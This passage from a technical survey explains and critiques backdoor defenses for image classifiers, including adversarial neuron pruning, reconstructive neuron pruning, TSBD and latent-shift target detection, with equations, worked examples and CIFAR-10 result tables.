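They also stress that PBP needs only 1% of the training data. With 1% of the AndroZoo training data, the ASR fell to 0.7–4.0%, but accuracy also fell, to 91.3–95.7%. About 90% of the apps are benign, so labeling every app benign would already give about 90% accuracy.

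The ASR on EMBER is hard to interpret because the attacker builds the trigger from features that already suggest a benign program. The trigger therefore works even on a network that has never had a backdoor, for which Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of 70%. Removing the backdoor alone would leave the ASR far above PBP's 15–18%. The repaired classifier is more likely to label programs in general as malware, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to benign programs that it mislabels this way.

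## Choosing neurons by their sensitivity to small weight changes

Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) scores neurons by changing them instead of only observing them. The defender scales every neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the combination of changes that causes the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, most of these errors go to the target label, even though the images don't contain the trigger. ANP then prunes the neurons responsible for these errors.

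### Causing the backdoor behavior without the trigger

When the defender perturbs neuron $k$, its output becomes

$$h_k = \phi\left((1+\delta_k)\, w_k^{\top} h + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\right)$$

where $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ are the relative changes to the weights and the bias. A $\delta_k$ of 0.1 makes the weights 10% larger. Both numbers must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. The defender looks for the changes that raise the loss on clean data the most:

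$$\max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\left((1+\delta) \odot w,\; (1+\xi) \odot b\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $L$ is the average loss on the defense data, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor. The search does not require knowing the trigger or the target label.

Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had no backdoor, one had a BadNets backdoor, and one had an input-aware backdoor. They used 300 small gradient steps and budgets of up to 0.3. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one and labeled most of the misclassified images "plane", the target label. The clean network most often mislabeled images as a different class.

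The larger size of the target class doesn't explain why a backdoored network misclassifies more images as that class when its weights change slightly. BadNets relabels 5% of the images in the other classes as "plane", which leaves "plane" with 7,250 training images and each other class with 4,750. Wu and Wang trained a clean network on data with the same imbalance, created by adding genuine images of planes, and its error rate was about the same as that of the first clean network. A network with a SIG backdoor was also more sensitive than the clean ones, although SIG leaves the class sizes unchanged.

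*BAN* confirms the finding and uses it to detect backdoors. Results from perturbation alone varied widely between random starts, so BAN also learns which inputs to the final layer support correct predictions, removes them, and classifies clean images using the remaining inputs. If the predictions concentrate on one label, BAN reports a backdoor. In tests with five attacks and three network designs, it flagged 290 of 300 backdoored networks and none of 60 clean ones. A defender can use a test like this before pruning to check whether a network is likely to have a backdoor.

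### Why dormant neurons react

On a clean image, a backdoor neuron might have a weighted input of 2 and a bias of −2.1, so the sum is −0.1 and ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the defender can raise the weighted input to 2.8 and shrink the bias to −1.26. The sum is then 1.54, so the neuron fires without the trigger. Its outgoing weights favor the target label, so firing pushes the prediction toward that label. Perturbing ordinary neurons also causes errors, but those neurons support many different labels.

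The perturbation has such a large effect here because the weighted input and the bias almost cancel. Wu and Wang explain the effect with a neuron whose weighted input and bias are both positive, which is a less convincing case. Scaling can then raise the output by at most 40%, so an output close to zero stays close to zero. For a positive weighted input $s$ and a negative bias $b$, the defender can make the neuron fire if

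$$(1+\epsilon)\,s > (1-\epsilon)\,|b|, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{|b|}{s} < \frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

The limit on the right is 1.22 for a budget of 0.1 and 2.33 for a budget of 0.4, so a larger budget can activate neurons that are further from firing. If the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no budget below 1 can activate the neuron.

This calculation holds the neuron's inputs fixed, but the defender also perturbs the earlier layers, and the changes compound. In a network without biases or normalization, increasing the weights in ten consecutive layers by 40% can multiply a signal by about 29.

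A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has no gradient, which is also why fine-tuning can miss it. Starting the search from random perturbations helps. In the example, about 44% of the random starts within a budget of 0.4 make the neuron fire, which gives the search a gradient to use.

### Learning the masks

The perturbations show that a network is sensitive, but the defender still has to decide which neurons to remove. ANP gives each neuron a mask and solves

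$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \left[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\left((m+\delta) \odot w,\; (1+\xi) \odot b\right) \right]$$

where $m$ is the list of masks and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is the masked network's loss on clean images, so it keeps masks high for neurons that the normal task needs. The second is its loss under the worst perturbation, which lowers the masks of neurons that can cause errors when perturbed. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

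Each neuron is either kept or removed in the end, but 4,810 neurons allow $2^{4810}$ combinations, too many to test one by one. Letting the masks take values between 0 and 1 allows a search with gradients instead.

In the example, lowering the mask limits how high the perturbation can raise the neuron's sum. With a budget of 0.4, the highest possible sum is $(m + 0.4) \times 2 - 1.26$, which is 1.54 for a mask of 1, 0.54 for a mask of 0.5, and −0.06 for a mask of 0.2. At 0.2, the defender can no longer make the neuron fire by perturbing it, so the neuron stops contributing to the second term.

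### One iteration

All masks start at 1. Each iteration takes a batch of 128 clean images and has four steps:

1. Draw a random $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for every neuron.
2. Move each of them by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clip any value outside the budget back to $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$.
3. Hold these perturbations fixed and update the masks by gradient descent on the full objective, with a learning rate of 0.2.
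4. Clip the masks to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the budget is 0.4 and a larger $\delta_k$ would raise the loss. A starting value of −0.3 becomes 0.1. A starting value of 0.1 becomes 0.5, which step 2 clips to 0.4. If the gradient for the neuron's mask is then 0.5, the mask falls from 1 to $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If the gradient is −0.3, the mask rises to 1.06 and step 4 returns it to 1. (This leaves out momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.)

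Wu and Wang run 2,000 iterations, prune every neuron with a mask below 0.2, and set all the other masks back to 1. They don't fine-tune the network afterwards, so the remaining neurons keep their original weights. The procedure took about four minutes, compared with a minute and a half for fine-tuning and 24 minutes for fine-pruning.

### The change for batch normalization

In networks with batch normalization, Wu and Wang apply the perturbations, like the masks, to the learned scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$, so that the normalization can't cancel them:

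$$h_k = \phi\left((m_k + \delta_k)\,\gamma_k\, \hat z_k + (1+\xi_k)\,\beta_k\right)$$

where $\hat z_k$ is the channel's value after normalization to a standard mean and spread. The scale takes the place of the weights and the shift takes the place of the bias.

A channel with a scale of 1 and a shift of −2 fires only when $\hat z_k$ is above 2. If $\hat z_k$ follows a normal distribution, that happens at about 2.3% of positions. With a budget of 0.4, the defender can change the scale to 1.4 and the shift to −1.2. The channel then fires when $\hat z_k$ is above 0.86, or at about 20% of positions.

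A pruned channel keeps its shift, but its output is the same for every image, so it can't signal that a trigger is present.

### Results with 500 clean images

Wu and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave the defender 500 of the remaining images. Of the six attacks they tested, BadNets and Blended poisoned 5% of the images outside the target class, while the clean-label attack and SIG poisoned 80% of the images in that class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), averaged over five runs of the defense.

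| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7% / 100% | 90.5% / 11.7% | 92.2% / 5.3% | 90.2% / 0.5% |
| Blended | 94.8% / 100% | 92.1% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 65.4% | 93.4% / 0.5% |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9% / 98.5% | 88.7% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 20.7% | 92.6% / 0.9% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.1% / 92.9% | 89.1% / 1.4% | 92.3% / 32.4% | 92.8% / 0.9% |
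| Clean-label | 93.8% / 99.9% | 91.3% / 12.5% | 91.9% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 4.0% |
| SIG | 93.6% / 94.3% | 91.2% / 0.4% | 91.6% / 0.3% | 93.4% / 0.3% |

ANP brought the ASR below 1% for five of the six attacks and lowered accuracy by 1.47 points on average. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for BadNets and 0.2 for SIG. Fine-tuning at twice the learning rate brought the average ASR down to 3.0%, compared with 1.2% for ANP, but lowered accuracy by 7 points. Other groups, including Zheng and colleagues, have since obtained worse results with ANP.

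Wu and Wang also learned masks without the perturbations, by setting $\alpha$ to 1. The ASR stayed high throughout the optimization, and no mask came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons, lowest masks first, still removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy also fell sharply. The backdoor neurons ranked fairly low, but so did some neurons that the normal task needed. With the perturbations, the same amount of pruning left clean accuracy fairly high.

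They repeated the main experiment with ten times as many clean images and with a tenth as many. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six attacks.

| Clean images | Average loss of accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9% | 3.7% (clean-label) |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 1.2% | 4.0% (clean-label) |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 2.1% | 5.7% (Blended) |

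More images mainly helped to preserve accuracy. The backdoor was almost as weak after ANP with 50 images as with 5,000, while fine-pruning with 50 images left an average ASR of 34%. Wu and Wang say that ANP always brings the ASR below 5%, even with 50 images, but the Blended result is an exception and varied widely between runs. Their BadNets results for 50 and 500 images have exactly the same ASR and standard deviation, which may be a copying mistake.

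ANP considers neurons in every layer, while fine-pruning considers only the last convolutional layer. The choice of layer mattered in a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output. Pruning two neurons from the second convolutional layer reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.0%. When Wu and Wang restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, pruning 150 neurons still left the ASR at 4.4% and reduced accuracy to 92.5%. They suggest that the neurons for a simple trigger tend to be in early layers. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding of trigger filters in the first layer of their digit network.

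### When a stronger search does worse

By default, ANP takes one step to find each perturbation. More steps find more damaging perturbations, which might be expected to expose backdoor neurons more reliably. Wu and Wang tested this on the Blended attack with 500 clean images:

| Steps | Neurons pruned, budget 0.1 | Accuracy / ASR, budget 0.1 | Neurons pruned, budget 0.4 | Accuracy / ASR, budget 0.4 |
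|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 93.6% / 65.2% | 233 | 93.4% / 0.5% |
| 2 | 188 | 93.1% / 13.4% | 239 | 94.1% / 1.3% |
| 5 | 235 | 93.0% / 1.1% | 281 | 93.6% / 5.3% |
| 10 | 259 | 92.7% / 0.9% | 296 | 94.3% / 31.3% |

With a budget of 0.1, one step was too weak to separate backdoor neurons from ordinary ones, but more steps fixed this. With a budget of 0.4, going from one step to ten raised the attack success rate from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so the stronger search flags too many neurons and fails to isolate the backdoor ones.

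The number of pruned neurons supports this explanation. Ten steps at the larger budget removed 63 more neurons than one step did, but the backdoor survived better and clean accuracy was higher. Many of the pruned neurons apparently mattered little to either task.

For both budgets, the number of steps that gave the highest clean accuracy also gave the highest ASR. A defender who compared these settings using only clean images would therefore have picked the one least effective against the backdoor.

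In one-step tests on BadNets, accuracy also fell at very large budgets because the masks no longer converged to a good solution, and ANP pruned neurons necessary for the normal task. A budget of 0.2 left an ASR of 7.45%. Wu and Wang consider budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 acceptable for ResNet-18, but MobileNet-V2, a smaller network design, failed to converge at the usual 0.4, so they had to lower its budget to 0.2.

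The number of iterations mattered less. After only 20 iterations, pruning the 4% of neurons with the lowest masks reduced the ASR of BadNets to 6.3%, but accuracy fell to 86.7%. A hundred iterations worked about as well as 2,000 when Wu and Wang pruned less than 8% of the neurons. With 2,000 iterations, they had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons before the ASR fell. They suspect that some neurons unrelated to the backdoor are also sensitive and receive low masks late in the optimization.

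### Why a threshold works better than a fraction

With the masks, the defender could prune either a fixed fraction of neurons or all neurons whose mask values are below a fixed threshold. Wu and Wang compared these rules on BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. ResNet-18 had a low ASR only after they pruned 5% of its neurons, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy if they pruned more than 5%. But any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave all four networks high accuracy and a low ASR.

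The number of backdoor neurons can differ between networks, and a threshold allows for this. Suppose two networks have 1,000 neurons each, with 20 backdoor neurons in the first and 80 in the second, and the masks perfectly separate backdoor neurons from ordinary ones. Pruning 5% removes 50 neurons from each, so the first network loses 30 ordinary neurons and the second keeps 30 backdoor neurons. A suitable threshold removes only the backdoor neurons, 20 from the first and 80 from the second. The wide range of thresholds that worked suggests that few important neurons had masks between 0.2 and 0.5.

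ANP's threshold, unlike CLP's, does not depend on the mean and standard deviation of a layer's scores, so there is no mathematical limit on how much of a layer ANP can prune. It still depends on learning good masks first, which required a different budget for MobileNet-V2. The four networks also had the same kind of backdoor. When Xu and colleagues later chose the threshold without looking at the ASR, ANP lowered a never-poisoned network's accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

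### Tuning on a known attack

The defender also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the ASR. Wu and Wang advise planting a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in another network, finding a value that removes it, and using that value on the suspect network. On BadNets, any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 kept the ASR below 4% and accuracy at 90% or more. The ASR for Blended and the clean-label attack also stayed low until $\alpha$ rose above about 0.5. A defender who chose 0.2 after testing on BadNets would therefore also have removed the Blended backdoor.

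This advice is useful because the defender can measure the ASR of a backdoor they planted themselves. But following it takes enough data and computing power to train a comparable network, which someone who outsourced the training may not have. The evidence that settings carry over covers only three attacks, none designed to evade ANP. It also concerns only $\alpha$, and not the number of steps, which mattered a lot for Blended.

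Tuning can't fully solve the problem when the backdoor uses neurons that the normal task needs. *PASTA* (2026) applies ANP to the feed-forward neurons of a vision transformer and reports that accuracy and ASR fall together. *BadSNN* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply in its spiking networks while the ASR stays high.

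## Choosing neurons by unlearning the clean task

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs a network slightly and looks for the neurons that cause errors. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, RNP, that disturbs the network much more. It trains the network to fail on clean images, then finds which filters it has to turn down to make the network work again. Like ANP, RNP needs a few hundred clean, labeled images and no knowledge of the trigger.

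### The procedure

Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss. Unlearning changes them to raise it. RNP has four steps:

1. Raise the loss on the defense data by updating every weight, until accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% for ten classes.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a mask of 1.
3. Lower the loss on the same images by changing only the masks. Clip each mask to the range from 0 to 1 after every update.
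4. Return to the original network and prune the filters whose masks ended below a threshold.

In symbols, the first and third steps are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} L(\theta), \qquad m^{*} = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the defense data, $\hat\theta$ contains the damaged weights, and $m$ lists the masks of the $n$ filters. The maximum is only nominal, because the defender stops at chance accuracy. The defender uses the damaged network only to find the masks, so the filters that survive pruning keep their original weights and RNP needs no fine-tuning.

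Li and colleagues reason that the normal task and the backdoor are largely independent, so raising the loss on clean images should damage the normal task but leave most of the backdoor in place. After this unlearning, the network tends to give every clean image the backdoor's target label. In tests with ten attacks, this revealed the correct target label every time. Neural Cleanse, an older method, identified it 15% of the time for SIG and never for one of the other attacks. But a network trained without a backdoor may also favor some label after unlearning, so the test can identify a suspect label but can't show that a backdoor exists.

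An example with invented numbers shows how the masks can find a backdoor filter. Suppose filter A adds its output to the correct label's score, and filter B adds its output to the target label's score. In the original network, B outputs 0.5 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones.

| Stage | Correct label's score, clean image | Target label's score, clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 | 0.5 |
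| After unlearning | 1 | 3 |
| After recovery, with B's mask at 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Original network with B pruned | 4 | 0 |

After unlearning, the target label scores highest on clean images. A's mask is already at its limit of 1, so only lowering B's mask can restore the correct answer. Pruning B from the original network then removes the backdoor, because a triggered image also scores 4 for the correct label and 0 for the target.

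### Why the recovery step is coarser

Unlearning can change all of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, while recovery can change only one number for each of its 4,810 neurons. Li and colleagues say unlearning works at the "neuron level" and recovery at the "filter level", although by "neuron" they effectively mean an individual weight.

If recovery could also change every weight, it could undo the unlearning. In the example, it could raise A's output from 1 back to 4, which is higher than B's 3, and nothing would mark B as suspicious. The masks cannot do this because they can only make a filter weaker.

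Li and colleagues compared all four combinations on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, by inspecting the network's internal response to a triggered image:

| What unlearning changes | What recovery changes | Response to the trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights | Almost unchanged |
| Filters | Filters | Almost unchanged |
| Filters | Weights | Weaker in deep layers, still present in shallow ones |
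| Weights | Filters | Removed |

The last combination, which RNP uses, also did best on accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). This supports the asymmetric design, though only for one simple attack.

Their explanation of why RNP works is less convincing. They say that coarse recovery forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons to replace lost clean features, and that a low mask value identifies a reused neuron. But a mask only scales a filter and can't give it a new function. Recovery more likely scales down filters that push clean images toward the wrong label, as in the example. This effect can't depend on the attack having a single target label, because RNP also reduced the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 92.2% to 1.2%.

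Recovery without unlearning left the ASR above 90% for all five attacks tested. Wu and Wang had found a similar result when they learned ANP's masks without perturbations. If a network already works on clean images, training the masks on those images does little to lower their values.

How the defender damages the network also affects how well pruning removes the backdoor. Li and colleagues tried training the network on the wrong labels that an unlearned network had predicted, instead of raising the loss on the correct ones. With this change, the input-aware attack still succeeded 76% of the time after pruning, compared with 15% for RNP.

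### Results on twelve attacks

Li and colleagues tested RNP on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images and twelve attacks. RNP reduced the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, while ANP left it at 14.25%. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18% with RNP, but the individual accuracies after pruning average 92.4%, so the published average is slightly too low.

Among attacks not designed to defeat RNP, the input-aware attack had the highest ASR after RNP, at 15.2%. Three attacks that hide the backdoor among clean features (feature collision, LIRA and Adaptive-Blend) had ASRs between 1.1% and 13.5%. Two attacks designed to defeat RNP had ASRs of 13% and 18%.

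RNP also worked on other image datasets. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the average ASR over six attacks was 3.4% after pruning, and accuracy fell by one point. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet-34, the average ASR over five attacks fell from 93.9% to 8.9%, while accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.9%.

The BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 took very little pruning. Removing 41 neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.2%. ANP removed 94 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5%. The outcome depended heavily on the mask threshold:

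| Threshold | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.9% | 0% |

Li and colleagues say that thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 consistently give the best results, but only the top of that range worked for this network. They also say the masks of backdoor filters fall almost to zero, but here the 18 filters whose pruning cut the ASR from 81% to 0.2% had masks of about 0.65 to 0.7. Their rule of pruning until accuracy has dropped by about two points would still have worked, because it leads to a threshold near 0.75.

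They also tried learning masks in only one of the network's four blocks of layers at a time. The last block gave an ASR of 6.5% and accuracy of 93.6%, while the first gave an ASR of 10.0% and accuracy of only 73.4%. Pruning worked better in the later layers of this network, although Wu and Wang had suggested that the neurons for a simple trigger tend to be in early layers.

The unlearned network may also be useful to other defenses. When Li and colleagues applied fine-pruning to it, the average ASR over ten attacks was 4%, compared with 50% when they applied fine-pruning to the original network.

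### More data, fewer poisoned images and smaller networks

When Li and colleagues increased RNP's defense data from 0.5% to 10% of the training set, the ASR of most attacks fell, but so did accuracy. For some attacks, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30%, and the clean-label and input-aware attacks were affected most. Li and colleagues suggest that the triggers in these attacks cover the whole image and resemble clean features, so unlearning on more clean data leads RNP to prune more of the neurons that the normal task needs.

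Too much unlearning might also explain it. In a separate test, continuing from 10 to 15 epochs sharply lowered accuracy for four of five attacks without lowering the ASR further. At the paper's batch size of 128, an epoch has four updates on 500 images and 40 on 5,000. With 5,000 images, a defender who checks accuracy only once per epoch could therefore keep damaging the network well after its accuracy has fallen to chance. Whatever the cause, a defender with thousands of clean images can use just a few hundred of them for RNP.

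A low poisoning rate is harder to work around, because the attacker chooses it. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned images | RNP | RNP, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 92.2% / 0.2% | 92.6% / 3.8% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 90.3% / 0.3% | 90.2% / 2.5% |
| 500 (1%) | 84.8% / 5.3% | 86.6% / 4.5% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 56.3% / 0% | 77.3% / 0.5% |

Li and colleagues label the last row 0.05%, but 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of 50,000. They suspect that the backdoor neurons are harder to separate from ordinary ones when so few images are poisoned. Fine-tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with 250 poisoned images the repaired network was still 15 points less accurate than before.

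RNP also did badly on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network. It reduced the ASR of three attacks to below 5%, but accuracy fell from about 76% to between 64% and 68%. Li and colleagues blame the small number of neurons in lightweight networks, but that can't be the whole reason, because MobileNet-V2 is also lightweight and kept at least 90% accuracy in the same tests.

### Scoring neurons by how far their weights move

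RNP uses unlearning to prepare a network for learning masks. Lin and colleagues take the score directly from the unlearning step, by measuring how much it changes each neuron's weights. For neuron $k$, the neuron weight change is

$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left|\hat\theta_{k,i} - \theta_{k,i}\right|$$

where $\theta_{k,i}$ is the neuron's $i$-th weight in the backdoored network and $\hat\theta_{k,i}$ is the same weight after unlearning. If a neuron's weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. Neurons with the highest scores are the suspects.

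Lin and colleagues arrived at this score by comparing two kinds of unlearning. Clean unlearning raises the loss on clean images. Poison unlearning raises the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, which makes the network forget the backdoor, but it requires the trigger. For BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSBA (which uses a different trigger for each image), the neurons that changed most in one kind of unlearning also tended to change most in the other.

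This conflicts with the idea behind RNP. Li and colleagues expect clean unlearning to leave backdoor neurons mostly unchanged, and say that a defender who skipped the recovery step should prune the neurons that change least, whereas Lin and colleagues prune the ones that change most. In the backdoored networks Lin and colleagues examined, many neurons responded more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones. Clean unlearning further raised these neurons' responses to triggered images but changed their responses to clean images only slightly. Lin and colleagues infer that strengthening the backdoor is an easy way for the network to get clean images wrong.

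At every fraction of neurons selected, the neurons whose weights changed most during unlearning overlapped more with those of highest trigger-activated change (TAC) than did the neurons chosen by fine-pruning, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), ANP or RNP. However, a neuron's score is the sum of its weight changes, so ranking neurons from all layers together can favor those with more weights. A filter in ResNet-18's first convolutional layer has 27 weights, while one in the last has 4,608 and can reach a high score through many tiny changes.

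### Resetting weights and fine-tuning gently

Neurons with high scores often help with clean images too, so Lin and colleagues do not remove them completely. Their two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD) takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores and pools their weights. In the original network, it then zeroes the 70% of these weights that changed most during unlearning and leaves the rest unchanged.

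Pooling the weights across neurons resets more weights in the worst neurons. Suppose the weights in one neuron change by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and those in another change by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Resetting the half of the pooled weights that changed most includes three from the first neuron and one from the second, while resetting half of each neuron's weights would leave out the first neuron's weight that changed by 0.7.

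Lin and colleagues compared the alternatives once each had reduced the ASR to 0.05% or less. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy was 82.3% with pooling, 71.6% when they reset a fixed share of each neuron's weights, and 74.2% when they reset whole neurons. Even pooling lowered accuracy by about ten points, so the network still needed repair.

For this second stage, they fine-tune the network on clean data with an added penalty on the size of the gradient:

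$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2$$

They chose the penalty because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients during unlearning than neurons in clean ones. Differentiating it exactly would be expensive, so each update uses an approximation:

1. Calculate the gradient $g_1$ at the current weights.
2. Take a trial step of length 0.05 in the direction of $g_1$, which raises the loss, and calculate the gradient $g_2$ there.
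3. Return to the current weights and update them with $0.3\,g_1 + 0.7\,g_2$.

The update therefore favors weights that keep the loss low even after a small disturbance. Unlike pruned neurons held at zero, the reset weights can change again during fine-tuning. On the same four attacks, ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy to about 91%, but the average ASR rose again to 5.3%. Adding the penalty kept the average ASR to 2.1% at almost the same accuracy.

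With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set as defense data, TSBD reduced the average ASR of eight attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 from 97.3% to 2.2%. Average accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.7%, mainly because three of the backdoored networks had been below the accuracy they could reach. The one with a SIG backdoor improved from 84.5% to 90.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, TSBD reduced the average ASR to 1.0%, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

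TSBD does not have RNP's problem with larger defense sets. As the defense data grew from 0.5% to 10% of the training set, average accuracy rose from 86.4% to 92.2%, and average ASR stayed at 3% or less. TSBD was less effective at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 5% or 10%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to smaller weight changes in the backdoor neurons.

The learning rate for fine-tuning is difficult to choose from clean accuracy alone. A rate of 0.001 gave the highest average accuracy, 92.5%, but the average ASR was still 7.1%, and the Blended attack succeeded 15% of the time. Lin and colleagues used 0.01, which gave an average accuracy of 91.7% and an average ASR of 2.2%.

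### Unlearning random noise

In a version presented at AAAI 2025, Lin and colleagues remove the need for clean images by unlearning on random pixels with random labels, which require knowing only the image size and the number of classes. For BadNets and Blended, the weight changes from this unlearning also correlated with those from poison unlearning. The defender runs 20 updates, scores each neuron as before, and prunes those with the highest scores.

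Pruning left a low ASR but often ruined the classifier. Without clean images, the defender can't repair it by fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues instead combine the pruned network with the original, which is still accurate on clean images but has the backdoor.

Simply averaging the two networks' weights doesn't work well, because it brings much of the backdoor back. They first use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move quantities from one set of places to another. In each layer, every neuron left in the pruned network supplies an equal share of mass. Each neuron position in the original network receives mass in proportion to its weight change, so the positions of suspected backdoor neurons receive the most. The cost of sending mass from neuron $i$ to position $j$ is the distance between their weights. The transport plan $T$ minimizes

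$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\|w_i - w_j\|_2$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the mass sent from neuron $i$ to position $j$. Each position then gets an average of the neurons that sent it mass, weighted by how much they sent.

Suppose a layer has two ordinary neurons, A and B, and a backdoor neuron, K. Their weight changes are 1, 1 and 2, and the defender has pruned K. A and B each supply half of the mass, and positions A, B and K must receive a quarter, a quarter and a half of it. The optimal plan leaves a quarter at A and a quarter at B and moves the remaining quarter from each to K, so K's new weights are the average of A's and B's.

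The last step averages this aligned network with the original:

$$\theta^{*} = \lambda\,\tilde\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\theta$$

where $\tilde\theta$ contains the aligned weights and $\theta$ the original ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of K's weights come from ordinary neurons. Lin and colleagues describe this as diluting the backdoor. They tested each part of the repair on CIFAR-10, including an attack called LF that avoids high-frequency patterns in its trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR:

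| Attack | Pruning only | Plain averaging | Averaging after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 40.6% / 0.02% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

The alignment matters. When Lin and colleagues sent equal or random amounts of mass to each position instead of basing the amounts on the weight changes, the results were poor for some attacks.

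The paper counts a defense as successful if the ASR ends below 20% and accuracy falls by less than 10 points. By this standard, the full method succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while CLP, the other method that needs no data, succeeded in two. The standard is generous, and on CIFAR-10 the full method still lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to 88.6% and left an average ASR of 5.8%. WaNet had the highest ASR, at 10.9%.

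The defender also has to choose how many neurons to prune and how to weight the two networks, without any images to check the result. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, pruning 5% to 25% of the neurons worked, and so did values of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.8. These wide ranges make it safer to choose without checking, but they come from tests on a single attack.

### Reconstructing trigger-activated change

Weight changes only indirectly show which neurons react to the trigger. In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed using clean images to estimate the reaction itself. They consider only the network's latent representation, the list of numbers that enters the final classification layer, because any effect of the trigger on the prediction has to pass through it.

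For each class $k$, they look for the smallest vector $s_k$ that, when added to the representation of every clean image, moves all of the images into that class:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the representation of image $i$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for classes $k$ and $j$. The constraint, which leaves out the final layer's biases, requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class. For each other class $j$, only the image furthest from class $k$ matters, because a vector that moves that image far enough moves the others far enough too. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 constraints to nine, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

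If class $k$ had only one rival, $j$, and the worst image scored 6 lower for $k$ than for $j$, the required vector would have length $6 / \|w_k - w_j\|_2$. A backdoor tends to bring the target class closer to all the other images, so the target's vector should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues flag a class as the target if its vector is shorter than average by more than two standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet.

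This method identified the target class for all six attacks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average, while the lowest class in a clean network was 1.48 below. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest class in a clean network was 2.45 below, so the limit of two standard deviations would have wrongly flagged that network.

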